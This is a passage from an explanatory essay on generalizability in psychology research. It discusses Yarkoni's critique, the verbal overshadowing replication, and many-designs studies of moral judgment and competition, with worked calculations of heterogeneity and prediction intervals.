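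A rough calculation from the published intervals shows that the distinction affects the conclusion. The table gives the 95% interval for the average effect, in percentage points, after adding different amounts of variation between sets of materials. Negative numbers mean that describing the robber reduced correct identifications.

| Assumed standard deviation between sets of materials | Description straight after the video | Description just before the lineup |
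| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | −7 to −1 | −20 to −12 |
| 5 points (0.05 as a standard deviation) | −14 to 6 | −27 to −6 |
| 10 points | −24 to 16 | −36 to 4 |
| 22 points (0.05 as a variance) | −48 to 40 | −60 to 28 |

If 0.05 is a standard deviation, the smaller effect becomes uncertain but the larger one, which is the better candidate for the word "robust", does not. The interval Yarkoni reports for 0.5 is also centred only about five or six points from zero, closer to the 4-point effect than to the 16-point one. His numbers therefore fit together best if he assumed standard deviations and analysed the study in which the description came straight after the video.

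The larger effect would become uncertain if its standard deviation between sets of materials were more than about eight points, and one video isn't enough to estimate that standard deviation. Changing the order of two tasks moved the effect by 12 points, so a difference of eight points between robbers is plausible. An earlier meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham, which Alogna and colleagues discuss, found an average effect of about 12% in studies that used various materials and delays. The results varied substantially, and a few studies found no effect or the opposite effect. But the studies were small and differed in many ways at once, so we can't attribute the spread in their results to differences between faces.

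Some evidence does support the general claim. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports significantly fewer correct identifications after witnesses gave a description, in both age groups, with materials other than the 1990 video. This is stronger evidence for the general claim than another laboratory's replication with the original video would have been.

An interval that includes zero can still provide evidence of an effect. Suppose the standard deviation between sets of materials is 10 points, so that the interval for the larger effect runs from −36 to 4. Someone who began with no opinion about the average effect should think it about 94% likely that describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it on average. With a standard deviation of 22 points, the figure is 77%. The replication therefore supports the general hypothesis, though much more weakly than the original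 interval of −20 to −12 suggests. Yarkoni's reanalysis shows that the strength of this evidence depends on the standard deviation between sets of materials, which the experiment could not measure and the reanalysis does not determine.

### What can happen and how often it happens

Not every experiment needs to support a general claim. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity* that researchers often want to know only whether something can happen, or whether a theory makes correct predictions in the laboratory. One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a soft cloth artificial mother even when a wire one supplied the milk. Harlow's cages were nothing like the wild, and he didn't randomly sample the monkeys or the artificial mothers. The result still counted heavily against the theory that infants become attached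 to their mothers because their mothers feed them.

Mook's argument depends on the difference between an *existence claim*, that something can happen, and a *frequency claim*, that it happens at a certain rate, or with a certain average size, across a certain range of situations. One good example can establish an existence claim, but a frequency claim needs a sample of situations.

Verbal overshadowing matters as an existence claim because, as Alogna and colleagues point out, people normally expect that going over something in their minds can only help them remember it. If describing one robber reliably makes him harder to identify, that expectation is not always right, whether or not the robber was typical.

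A court deciding how much to trust a witness who gave a description needs a frequency claim, and so does a police force deciding whether to stop asking for descriptions before lineups. Both need to know how large the effect is across the faces, lineups and delays that occur in real investigations. Mook's argument defends the 1990 experiment but doesn't justify using it to estimate that size. The phrase "a robust verbal overshadowing effect" could express either kind of claim, and a reader can easily accept it as a claim that the effect can occur but remember it as a frequency claim.

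An existence claim still requires enough data. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, agreed with nearly everything in Yarkoni's preprint but thought that even slow generalization could be too generous, because a result may not hold even in the situation where it was observed. Someone who rolls a new die ten times and gets three sixes has learned almost nothing about that die. One of the 1990 experiments was similarly imprecise. It found a drop of 22 points, with a confidence interval from less than 1 point to 44. When the 31 laboratories used roughly the same order of tasks, they found a drop of 4 points.

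Gelman's point is a reason to value replications that reuse the original materials, but Yarkoni is sceptical of them. Yarkoni argues that a study's influence is not a good enough reason to repeat it, and that a successful replication can even do harm by leading researchers to think the new data support a broad claim that the original data never supported. That is a fair warning about the word "robust". But the replication also gave much better estimates for the original video and showed how much the timing mattered. Gelman is more careful, saying that researchers should reject the claim that the data are strong evidence for the hypothesis, which is different from rejecting the hypothesis.

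### A population that nobody can define

Yarkoni's extra term represents variation across a population of situations, and several commentators doubted that any such population exists. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, argue that nobody can define the full set of ways to operationalize a psychological concept, and that a concept such as memory is more than the tasks researchers use to study it. They call Yarkoni's approach "neo-operationalism" and conclude that his diagnosis is wrong.

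Crime videos illustrate the first objection. They vary in length and lighting, and the robber may be close to the camera or far away, masked or unmasked, with a striking face or an ordinary one. There is no list of all possible crime videos, and no rule for how many should show masked robbers. The standard deviation of the effect depends on the mix of videos, so it has no single true value.

In another commentary, *Random Effects Won't Solve the Problem of Generalizability*, Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips argue that in many designs the variation between stimuli is systematic. For instance, describing a face might impair recognition more when the face is hard to put into words. A model that treats faces as random would then average over easy and hard ones in whatever proportion the researcher included, hiding the pattern that a psychologist most wants to find.

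These objections count against any precise number for the missing variation, including Yarkoni's, but they defend general claims less well. The claim that describing a face "usually" makes it harder to recognize has the same problem, because "usually" has no definite meaning without some range of faces and situations, and a researcher who refuses to define that range can't claim to know what happens in most of it.

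The range can often be narrower. A police force could use photographs of suspects from its own records and build the lineups by its normal rules. The results would then cover the lineups it uses, which may be all it wants to know about. Another way around the problem is to put internal validity first, as Simonsohn (2025) proposes in *Stimulus Plots* on the Data Colada blog. For verbal overshadowing, this could mean choosing robbers and lineups that help to separate damaged memory from greater caution, without trying to represent all robbers.

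Lakens and colleagues argue that psychology already has two established ways to evaluate generalizability, which they call falsificationist and confirmationist. On a falsificationist view, the general hypothesis is a conjecture, and nobody has to prove that it holds for all faces. Researchers derive predictions from it, test them, and restrict or abandon the hypothesis when the predictions fail. They don't need to sample faces randomly, because a single well-chosen face can expose an error.

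This is a reasonable account of how a research programme might proceed over many years, but it doesn't make one video a strong test. If describing a face harmed recognition for half of all faces and helped for the other half, a randomly chosen video would have an even chance of showing harm, and having more laboratories reuse it wouldn't change that chance. The general hypothesis gains little support from passing a test it would often pass even if it were false. To test it more strongly, researchers have to use different videos, which is also what Yarkoni wants.

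### Theory and dependence on context

In *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), Donkin and colleagues argue that Yarkoni relied too heavily on collecting varied observations. In their view, people can generalize when they have a theory that explains what different cases have in common. They add that expecting the future to resemble past observations is especially risky in psychology, because people behave differently when their knowledge changes. For example, witnesses who had read about verbal overshadowing might describe a face differently or become more careful at the lineup.

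The two studies in the 2014 replication provide some support for this view. Moving the description changed both the delay before it and the delay between it and the lineup. In one study, participants gave the description straight after the video, then waited 20 minutes for the lineup. In the other, they waited 20 minutes after the video, gave the description and went straight on to the lineup. Alogna and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which delay was responsible.

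The answer would matter in practice. Witnesses rarely look at a lineup immediately after describing a suspect, so if the effect requires this, it will seldom occur in real cases. But witnesses nearly always give their description some time after the crime, so if a delay before the description is enough, the effect could be common. An experiment that varied the two delays independently could separate these explanations with very few videos, whereas repeating both studies with 50 more videos would not.

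But researchers who have a theory still need to vary their materials. *When do words hurt?* reports that the demands of the final memory task can change or even reverse the effect of putting a memory into words. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, which takes a computational approach, argues that the effect also depends on the other faces in the lineup. If so, even a good theory predicts that results will vary from one lineup to another.

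Writing the theory as equations wouldn't change this. A formal model of face recognition might include one quantity for how similar the other faces are to the robber's and another for how much describing him alters the stored memory of his face. With one lineup, a researcher can choose values that fit that lineup but can't check whether the model predicts the right change when the faces become more alike. A formal theory makes it clearer which features to vary and what effects to expect, but researchers still have to vary them.

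### Yarkoni's remedies

Yarkoni organized *Replies to Commentaries on The Generalizability Crisis* around three questions: how serious the problems are, whether there are more productive ways to think about them than generalizability, and what researchers should do about them. His original article had already offered three answers to the last question.

The bluntest advice is to do something else. Some questions about human behaviour may be so sensitive to context that no affordable study could cover enough situations to give a general answer. A researcher who realizes this might be better off working on another question, or in another field.

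Yarkoni's second suggestion is to adopt qualitative methods. If a p-value has little to do with the claim in an article's title, the researcher is already relying on judgment to connect them. Setting out that judgment in words, with careful descriptions of particular cases and no statistics, would be more honest. But for a frequency claim, this leaves out what the reader wanted to know. A careful account of how several witnesses struggled after describing a suspect could suggest an explanation, but a court couldn't learn from it how much less reliable such witnesses are.

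The remaining option is to keep the statistics and adopt better standards. Yarkoni recommends drawing more conservative conclusions, taking descriptive research more seriously, and fitting models that include more sources of variation. He wants researchers to build variation into their designs and report how large it is. He also encourages riskier predictions, which would probably fail if the theory were wrong, and more attention to whether a finding helps predict behaviour in practice.

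Using more videos need not require more participants. Suppose that the larger effect in the 2014 replication really averages −16 points across videos, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them. The laboratories could have prepared ten videos, each with its own lineup, and randomly assigned each participant to watch one. The 95% interval for the average effect would typically have run from about −25 to −8, even with a stricter cut-off to allow for the small number of videos. With one video and the same assumed variation, it runs from −36 to 4. The main extra work would have been filming nine more robberies and finding faces for nine more lineups.

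With ten videos, the laboratories could also have roughly estimated how much the effect varies from face to face, a value Yarkoni had to assume.

The easiest reform is to change the text of an article. Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed in 2017 that every empirical paper should include a "constraints on generality" statement, in which the authors say which participants, materials and procedures they expect their result to apply to, and why. Simons had been an editor of the verbal overshadowing replication, which makes it a natural test of the idea. The analysis included only White students aged 18 to 25, because the robber was White and earlier work suggested that the effect is weaker for faces of another race. In a constraints statement, the authors would have to report this restriction and say whether they expected the same result with a different robber.

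Such a statement is only a prediction, and authors can write one without any evidence, but it gives later researchers something definite to test. If the authors had written that they expected a similar effect with any unmasked White man in a fair lineup, another team could have tested this with a different robber. If they had limited the claim to the original video, nobody could fairly have accused them of generalizing too far, but a police force would have had little reason to change how it interviews witnesses.

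## Fifteen teams testing five hypotheses

The 31 laboratories that repeated the verbal overshadowing experiment all used the same video. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, independent teams each designed their own test of the same hypothesis, and the coordinators randomly assigned participants among the designs. Such a *many-designs study* measures *design heterogeneity*, the variation in effect size, beyond sampling error, between designs that test the same hypothesis.

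Psychologists already test old ideas with new materials, but the results are hard to compare because different laboratories recruit different people and researchers may choose materials that suit their own views. For example, Landy and colleagues note that researchers who think moral judgment is intuitive tend to use simple, emotional stories, while those who think it depends on reasoning use more complicated ones. If a test with new materials fails, the researchers may not publish it, or others may blame the new method. In a many-designs study, all participants come from the same pool, and the coordinators commit in advance to publishing every result.

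### How the teams worked

The coordinators emailed colleagues who studied moral judgment and asked for effects that had some initial evidence and that other groups could test. They chose five, each supported by one study that was unpublished at the time. Three came from the coordinators' own research and two from members of other teams.

They then recruited 15 teams of one to five people, ranging from graduate students to full professors. Each team received the hypotheses as open questions. For instance, the hypothesis that people trust negotiators less after an extreme first offer became the question of whether such an offer increases trust, decreases it or leaves it unchanged. Except for four teams that included researchers behind the original studies, the teams did not know what the original study had found, how it had worked or what the other teams were doing. Some teams worked on only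 some of the questions. Including the original materials, there were 64 designs, 12 or 13 for each hypothesis.

Every design had to be an online self-report questionnaire that took five minutes or less. The main test had to be a simple comparison or, for one hypothesis, a correlation.

In the first sample, 7,500 people in the United States completed the study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person answered one randomly chosen design for each of the five hypotheses, in random order, so a typical design had 550 to 600 participants. The coordinators later ran all 64 designs again with 7,500 people from a survey company. They registered their analyses in advance.

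### The results for each hypothesis

The five hypotheses were:

- **Awareness of prejudice:** when asked directly, people report having automatic negative associations with negatively stereotyped groups.
- **Extreme offers:** people trust negotiators less if they open with an extreme offer instead of a moderate one.
- **Needless work:** people think better of someone's morals if that person keeps working without needing the money.
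- **Drugs in sport:** people object to performance-enhancing drugs more because the league bans them than because the law does.
- **Morality and happiness:** people who judge actions by rules and duties, not by consequences, are happier.

The teams used different rating scales, so Landy and colleagues converted the results to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. A d of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Most designs for awareness of prejudice had only one condition, so their d measures how far the average answer is from a reference point, such as the middle of the scale. For morality and happiness, the table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive number means that the result was in the direction of the original hypothesis.

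| Hypothesis | Range of effects, first sample | Range of effects, second sample | Pooled estimate, both samples (95% interval) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of prejudice | −0.69 to 1.16 | −0.95 to 0.79 | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.19) | Moderate evidence against |
| Extreme offers | 0.06 to 2.41 | 0.00 to 1.42 | 0.82 (0.55 to 1.08) | Supported |
| Needless work | −0.23 to 0.90 | −0.05 to 0.70 | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39) | Supported |
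| Drugs in sport | −0.45 to 0.34 | −0.37 to 0.26 | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) | Moderate evidence against |
| Morality and happiness (correlation) | −0.03 to 0.29 | −0.17 to 0.24 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) | Strong evidence against |

The ranges come from the study's *Supplements* (2019), which list the effect for every design. The 1.16 corrects a printed value of 0.42. The averages and standard deviations beside the printed value imply about 1.16, and only that figure fits the pooled estimate for that sample.

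The verdicts follow the Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit the hypothesis with how well they fit no effect. The pooled correlation between morality and happiness is statistically significant, but Landy and colleagues, including the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, considered it too small to count as support.

All five hypotheses held up with the original materials when Landy and colleagues combined the two samples, but three failed across the full set of designs. Replications with the original materials would therefore have been misleading about those three general claims. Landy and colleagues warn against treating two out of five as a typical success rate, since five hypotheses are far too few to establish one.

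They also report that different teams' materials gave significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five hypotheses, all except extreme offers. Their discussion says this happened for all four in the first sample, but the tests listed in the *Supplements* show it for only three in each sample, and for four only when counting both samples. The hypotheses about awareness of prejudice and drugs in sport had significant effects in both directions in each sample. The only significant reversal for needless work, −0.23, shrank to −0.05 in the second sample.

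In the first sample, the true effects for needless work had an estimated standard deviation of 0.30 across designs, nearly as large as the average effect of 0.33. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one new design in seven would have a true effect in the opposite direction. A single design with 550 participants estimates its own effect with a standard error of about 0.08, but the standard error rises to about 0.31 when the same result is used to estimate the average effect across designs.

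Yarkoni had to assume a value for this kind of variation, but here the data provide a rough estimate. With 13 designs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.2 to 0.5. A later study of competition and morality used 45 designs to estimate this variation more precisely.

### Two questions about prejudice

A team from New York University tested awareness of prejudice with one statement. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that, whatever their conscious beliefs about equality, they had automatic negative associations with members of stigmatized groups. The team compared the average answer with the midpoint, "neither agree nor disagree". On average, people disagreed, with d = −0.69 in the first sample and −0.66 in the second.

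Adam Hahn and Simone Dohle first told participants that automatic associations can conflict with conscious beliefs. For example, someone might know that a fashion model's body is not a healthy ideal and still react to it positively. Participants then rated their automatic associations with six groups, from more negative to more positive. Hahn and Dohle compared the ratings of African, Latino and Asian Americans with those of White Americans, and the ratings of gay people with those of straight people. They left out non-White participants' answers on race and non-straight participants' answers on sexual orientation. Participants reported less favourable associations with the stigmatized groups (d = 0.42 in the first sample and 0.41 in the second).

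Both designs are reasonable. The New York team asked people whether they had negative associations, which is close to the wording of the hypothesis. Someone might disagree with the statement, though, because it sounds like a confession of prejudice, or because it describes the associations as unconscious and so hard to know about. Hahn and Dohle avoided this by asking about each group separately. But a participant who gave White Americans a 6 and African Americans a 5 would count towards the hypothesis even though both ratings are positive. People can truthfully deny having negative associations with one group and still report warmer feelings about another.

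Two designs for needless work differ less obviously. Miaolei Jia and Isabel Ding described a 65-year-old man with enough savings to last the rest of his life, who either continued to work or retired. Participants rated how praiseworthy his moral character was, and the man who retired got slightly higher ratings (d = −0.23, then −0.05). Jun Pang described a manager who inherited a large sum from his aunt and either stayed in his job or left to live a different life. Participants rated how moral, honest, respectable, reliable and noble he was, and the man who stayed got much higher ratings (d = 0.66, then 0.70).

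Retiring at 65 is normal, so participants may infer little about a person's morals from it, whereas leaving a job after an inheritance may look irresponsible. But Pang also asked different questions, and a participant might call the manager reliable just because he stayed. With only these two designs, a researcher can't tell whether the story or the questions caused the gap.

### Hypotheses, teams and materials

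Some psychologists have suggested that certain researchers have a flair for producing experiments that work. If so, the same teams should have found large effects for several hypotheses. Landy and colleagues tested this with *intraclass correlations*, which measure how much more alike results are when they share a hypothesis or a team.

In the first sample, the intraclass correlation for the hypothesis was 0.40, so differences between hypotheses accounted for roughly 40% of the variance in effects. The correlation for the team was −0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. A negative value means that results from the same team varied slightly more than chance would predict. In the second sample, the correlations were 0.32 for the hypothesis and −0.18 for the team. After accounting for hypothesis and team in the first sample, the true effects still had a standard deviation of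 about 0.49, so much of the variation came from the particular materials a team wrote for a particular hypothesis.

The 40% estimate is uncertain (95% interval 15% to 86%) and is as high as it is in large part because extreme offers had large effects. For the three hypotheses about moral judgment alone, the intraclass correlation for the hypothesis was about 0.2 in each sample.

The result for teams is good evidence that no team reliably produced bigger effects in the original direction, but weaker evidence about their skill. The teams didn't know which direction the original studies had supported, and a skilful test of a false hypothesis should show no effect. A team that designed five excellent tests could have had two large effects and three near zero, and its skill would not show up in this analysis.

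### What the second sample reproduced

The designs' 64 effects in the first sample correlated at 0.92 with their 64 effects in the second. The correlation would have been low if the spread of results had been mostly noise.

That figure partly reflects the gap between hypotheses, because designs about extreme offers usually had large effects both times. Correlations for each hypothesis separately, calculated from the effects listed in the *Supplements*, give a better idea of whether the differences between designs are real:

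| Hypothesis | Correlation between the two samples across designs |
| --- | --- |
| Extreme offers | 0.97 |
| Awareness of prejudice | 0.89 |
| Needless work | 0.84 |
| Drugs in sport | 0.75 |
| Morality and happiness | 0.62 |

The differences were stable for the first four hypotheses. For the fifth, on morality and happiness, the correlation falls to about 0.3 when one design is excluded. That design, by Christopher Bauman and Elizabeth Mullen, showed a clear positive relationship in both samples. The other 12 designs show little sign of stable differences.

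The effect sizes were less stable than their order. The effect was significantly smaller in the second sample in 21 of the 64 designs, and significantly larger in only one. The average for extreme offers fell from 1.04 to about 0.6. Landy and colleagues had expected the cheaper Mechanical Turk sample to give the smaller effects, if anything, and could only guess that the two groups differed in some way.

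Significance was less stable too. Of the 44 significant results in the first sample, 13 were not significant in the second, while 6 of the 20 nonsignificant results became significant. A reader who compared only p-values would underestimate how consistent the designs were.

### Designs that test the hypothesis poorly

A design can give the same result every time and still test a hypothesis poorly. Bauman and Mullen asked people how much they tended to associate, for example, old age with bad and youth with good, on a scale from "not at all" through "slightly" and "moderately" to "very much". They compared the average with "moderately", so an answer of "slightly" counted against the hypothesis. In the first sample, the average fell about halfway between "slightly" and "moderately", giving a d of −0.39.

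The largest effect supporting the same hypothesis came from Michael Hall and Walter Sowden. They asked strong supporters of one American political party to choose an emoji for their first reaction to a supporter of the other party, and compared their answers with those of people who supported neither. Their comparison probably measures political hostility more than awareness of automatic prejudice.

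Landy and colleagues tried to address this objection by asking other researchers to judge the designs. In a survey run alongside the study, 141 researchers predicted the results from the materials, and their average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the observed effects. Respondents also rated how informative each design was, from 0 to 10. Better-rated designs tended to show larger effects in the original direction, with a correlation of 0.31. When Landy and colleagues removed the 18 designs rated below 5, the conclusions for all five hypotheses were much the same.

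This is a useful check, but it depends on whether researchers can recognize a valid design. Haucke, Hoekstra and van Ravenzwaaij (2021), in *When numbers fail*, tested this with 259 researchers who had published in psychology journals. They made weaker versions of three published experiments by reducing the difference between conditions. For instance, in a famous study of how people justify having done something dull for little money, they raised the small payment to bring it closer to the large one. Participants were worse at working out what the weaker versions were testing, but their ratings of the studies' quality only partly reflected the loss of validity. High ratings therefore don't guarantee that a design tests the right thing.

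Poor validity can't explain all of the spread in the same way. Careless answers or a weak manipulation would pull an effect towards zero but would not reliably reverse it. A reversal in both samples needs another explanation, such as a badly placed reference point or a different reading of the hypothesis.

### Short online questionnaires

Landy and colleagues argue that limiting teams to five-minute questionnaires more likely reduced the differences between designs than exaggerated them. Longer laboratory experiments, with actors, complicated manipulations and measures of behaviour, give researchers more choices that could lead to different results. The coordinators also recruited teams through their own professional networks, which probably made the designs even more similar.

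The argument is plausible, but several of these short designs used only one story in each condition. The designs would probably have differed less if every team had written several, as M. Brent Donnellan and colleagues did with their six scenarios for needless work. The study's estimate of heterogeneity therefore applies to brief questionnaires, many with very few stimuli, and could be too high or too low for other kinds of experiment.

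Cohen's d also complicates comparisons between designs. It divides by the standard deviation of the responses, so two designs that shift opinion equally can have different effect sizes if one question produces more varied answers. Landy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare raw results between designs, and suggest that teams in future studies use a common measure.

### What an average over designs means

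In the first sample, 12 of the 13 designs testing the awareness of prejudice hypothesis gave significant results, seven in favour and five against. The pooled estimate of 0.00 therefore does not mean that the individual designs found no effect.

The pattern is clearer if we group the designs by what they compared. Nine compared answers with the middle of a scale or an even split between "yes" and "no", and six of these had negative effects in the first sample and seven in the second. The other four compared two sets of answers, as Hahn and Dohle did, and all four had positive effects in both samples. We chose this grouping after seeing the results, and those four made quite different comparisons. But it suggests that the average mixes at least two questions: whether most people say they have negative associations, and whether people report worse reactions in some cases than in others. We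 can't answer either question from an average of zero.

The hypothesis about needless work is similarly ambiguous, because it does not specify whom the worker should be compared with. Some teams compared the worker with a person who quit, and others with a person who kept working out of need. For extreme offers, the teams also had to decide what counts as extreme. The New York team's extreme seller asked $130,000 for a product worth about $100,000, while its moderate seller asked $110,000. A wider gap might well have produced a larger effect, so the pooled estimate of 0.82 depends on the offers the teams chose. The direction of the effect is more informative, since it was the same in nearly every design.

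Landy and colleagues reply that their main aim was to measure the spread of results, and that judging the five hypotheses was secondary. They accept that vague hypotheses would lead teams to create very different experiments, and recommend working out the theory more fully first. They consider their own five specific enough to avoid this problem. That seems too generous for the hypothesis about awareness of prejudice, where the New York and Cologne teams both followed the wording but asked different questions.

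## Forty-five experiments on competition and morality

Landy and colleagues had 12 or 13 designs for each hypothesis. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) used 45 designs to test a single hypothesis, that competition affects how morally people behave.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Adam Smith thought that markets civilized the people who traded in them, while Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected markets to encourage dishonesty and other vices. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech studied the question in a laboratory by letting participants give up money to prevent the death of a mouse. More participants did so when deciding on their own than when trading in a market. Other economists then ran experiments with different designs, and their results were inconclusive.

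These experiments differed in their participants as well as in how they created competition and measured morality, so design may not fully explain the disagreement. The question was also much broader than any of the experiments. Huber and colleagues point out that Falk and Szech asked whether market interaction erodes moral values, not whether taking part in a double auction makes people more likely to kill a mouse.

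### From 95 proposals to 45 experiments

Huber and colleagues advertised for teams on mailing lists, on social media and by email. A team could have one or two members, and needed at least one doctorate in a relevant field and at least one earlier paper reporting an experiment. The coordinators invited 102 teams to submit a design, and 95 did. They had decided to run no more than 50, so they drew 50 at random with a computer script they had registered in advance. Four teams then failed to deliver their software, and one design did not work on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants. That left 45 designs by 86 researchers.

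The random draw partly answers the objection that nobody can define a population of designs. The population here is narrow but definite, consisting of the experiments that researchers with this background propose when given this question and these rules. Each experiment had to compare a competition condition with a control condition, using different people in each. It also had to run online in 15 minutes or less, pay real money and involve no deception.

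In January 2022, a common welcome page randomly assigned participants to one of the 90 conditions. It assigned them in batches of four so that people in group experiments would not wait long for partners. In all, 18,123 people finished, or about 400 per design.

Three of the designs show how much freedom the rules left:

- Participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each one they said they had solved. In the competition condition, they earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. The measure of immorality was how much they exaggerated.
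- Participants moved sliders to the middle of a line. In the competition condition, the best of 25 players won £10. Everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.
- Groups of four turned words into numbers. In the competition condition, players received symbolic medals according to their rank. Each player could then pay a small amount to raise or lower the others' earnings.

In the puzzle experiment, competition increases the reward for lying, so participants might cheat more because of the money rather than because they have a rival. The slider experiment avoids this problem, but it tests whether competition affects a later decision unrelated to winning. Both experiments fit the coordinators' question.

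### The average effect and the spread around it

Huber and colleagues analysed the data first with the regression each team had registered for its own design, then with a common regression for all 45. The table gives effects as Cohen's d, where a negative number means people behaved less morally under competition.

| Result | Each team's own analysis | Common analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect (95% interval) | −0.085 (−0.147 to −0.022) | −0.086 (−0.144 to −0.027) |
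| Designs with a significant negative effect | 8 | 7 |
| Designs with a significant positive effect | 2 | 2 |
| Designs with no significant effect | 35 | 36 |
| Standard deviation of true effects (95% interval) | 0.185 (0.147 to 0.259) | 0.169 (0.140 to 0.254) |

The average effect is small, less than half of the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. The counts use the ordinary 5% level.

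The standard deviation of true effects, usually written τ (tau), measures design heterogeneity. A design's true effect is the result it would give with unlimited participants from the same pool, and τ describes how widely these true effects vary around their average. Nobody can observe them directly. The 45 estimates differ partly because the true effects differ and partly because of sampling error. A *random-effects meta-analysis* separates the two by treating each estimate as a sum:

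estimate from design i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average effect over designs, and uᵢ, which has variance τ², is the difference between design i's true effect and that average. Researchers can calculate the variance of the sampling error, eᵢ, from the responses within the design, so they know how much the estimates should differ by chance alone.

To measure how much the 45 estimates actually differ, the researcher takes each estimate's distance from the weighted average, divides it by the estimate's standard error, squares the result and adds up all 45. If every design had the same true effect, this total, called Cochran's Q, would be about 44, one less than the number of designs. In the common analysis it was 161.5. The excess of 117.5 is 72.8% of the total, which is the estimated share of the variation that comes from differences between the designs.

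If the standard errors were all equal, τ² would be the squared standard error multiplied by 161.5/44 − 1 = 2.67. The average standard error was 0.108, which gives a τ of about 0.18. The published value of 0.169 is slightly lower because some designs were more precise than others.

The standard error of the average effect is then roughly √((0.169² + 0.108²)/45), or 0.030. As in the honesty study, adding participants helps little. With unlimited participants in the same 45 designs, the standard error would still be 0.025. Dividing the original 18,000 people among 90 designs would have lowered it to 0.024, but would have required programming another 45 experiments.

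### What to expect from a new design

The confidence interval of −0.144 to −0.027 describes uncertainty about the average over designs. Someone who plans or reads a single experiment needs a *prediction interval*, the range that should contain the true effect in a new design from the same population. It combines τ with the uncertainty about the average:

−0.086 ± 2.02 × √(0.169² + 0.030²) = −0.43 to 0.26

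The multiplier is 2.02 instead of 1.96 because 45 designs give only an estimate of τ. This interval is about six times as wide as the confidence interval and extends well above and below zero. The teams' own analyses give an interval from −0.46 to 0.29.

If true effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten new designs would have a positive effect, and two new designs would have true effects in opposite directions about 42% of the time. Earlier experiments could therefore have reached opposite conclusions even if each team had worked carefully and recruited thousands of people from the same population.

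A researcher who runs one randomly chosen design with 10,000 participants has about a 61% chance of finding a significant harmful effect of competition and a 23% chance of finding a significant beneficial one. If the design's true effect is one standard deviation below the average, the result will be close to −0.26, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.22. A reader would conclude that competition clearly makes people less moral, and would believe the effect is three times as large as the average across designs. If the true effect is one standard deviation above the average, the result will be close to 0.08, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.12, and the reader would conclude that competition makes people slightly more moral. Repeating either experiment with the same materials would lead to the same conclusion as before.

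Huber and colleagues make the same point with an interval of −0.477 to 0.308 for the estimate from a single design of the usual size. But their figure for statistical power seems too optimistic. They state that one design, however large its sample, can have 80% power only for effects of at least 0.302. That number is 2.8 times 0.108, the sampling error with 400 participants. With unlimited participants, the relevant quantity is τ, which is 0.169, and 2.8 times that is about 0.47. By that calculation, one design could reliably detect the general effect of competition only if that effect were more than five times as large as the average they found.

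There is some reason to doubt the assumption that the designs' effects follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, with this average and this τ, about 12 of the 45 designs should have had a significant negative effect and about three a significant positive one. The actual numbers were seven and two. Perhaps a few extreme designs produced much of the spread.

Uneven dropout may explain some of these. In four designs, the share of people who quit before the end differed significantly between the two conditions, so those who finished may not have been comparable. Effects in these four designs were about 0.26 lower than in the others. Accounting for this dropout shrinks the average effect from −0.086 to −0.066 and τ from 0.169 to 0.153, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

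### Analyses, quality ratings and design features

The choice of analysis made little difference. The average effect had a p-value of 0.008 with the teams' own analyses and 0.004 with the common one. Huber and colleagues had decided in advance to call results "statistically significant" below 0.005 and "suggestive" between 0.005 and 0.05, so the first result was suggestive and the second statistically significant, but the two estimates differ by only 0.001. Using a common analysis reduced τ² by about a sixth, so most of the variation seems to come from the experiments themselves.

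Weak designs are another possible source of variation. Before data collection, each team rated ten other designs from 0 to 10 on how informative a test they provided. The average rating was 6.0. Better-rated designs had slightly less negative effects, by 0.034 per point (standard error 0.031), but the ratings explained virtually none of the variation.

Huber and colleagues also split the designs into halves by rating and found suggestive evidence of a harmful effect in the lower-rated half but not in the higher-rated half. This isn't good evidence that the halves differ, because each contains only 22 or 23 designs and one can pass the threshold for suggestive evidence while the other just misses it. The analysis of all 45 designs is a better test, but its estimate is imprecise. At the upper end of its 95% interval, each extra rating point would raise the effect by about 0.095, enough to cancel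 the average harm in a design rated one point above average. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to validity, as Haucke and colleagues found. So the study cannot rule out that the best experiments would show no harm on average.

The variation between designs was also weaker among the higher-rated half, where the evidence for it was only suggestive.

The obvious features of the designs also explained little of the heterogeneity. Huber and colleagues recorded whether each design measured cheating, donations, generosity to other players or something else, whether winning paid money, and whether the moral choice affected the chance of winning, as it did in 26 designs, including the puzzle experiment. Together, these features explained 6.4% of the heterogeneity. The study had so few designs of each kind that it could easily have missed a real difference between kinds.

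### Populations and designs compared

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) compared the variation between designs with the variation between populations in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*. For populations, they used 70 estimates from projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiment, including the one on verbal overshadowing. For designs, they had only 11 estimates, ten from the study by Landy and colleagues and one from the competition study.

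They express heterogeneity as a factor, H, by which a researcher would have to multiply a study's standard error to make it cover the variation as well:

H = √((σ² + τ²)/σ²)

Here σ is the ordinary standard error, and an H of 1 means no heterogeneity. The median H was 1.08 for populations, 3.36 for designs, and 4.08 when different analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data. The competition study had an H of 1.92, the lowest of the 11 values for designs.

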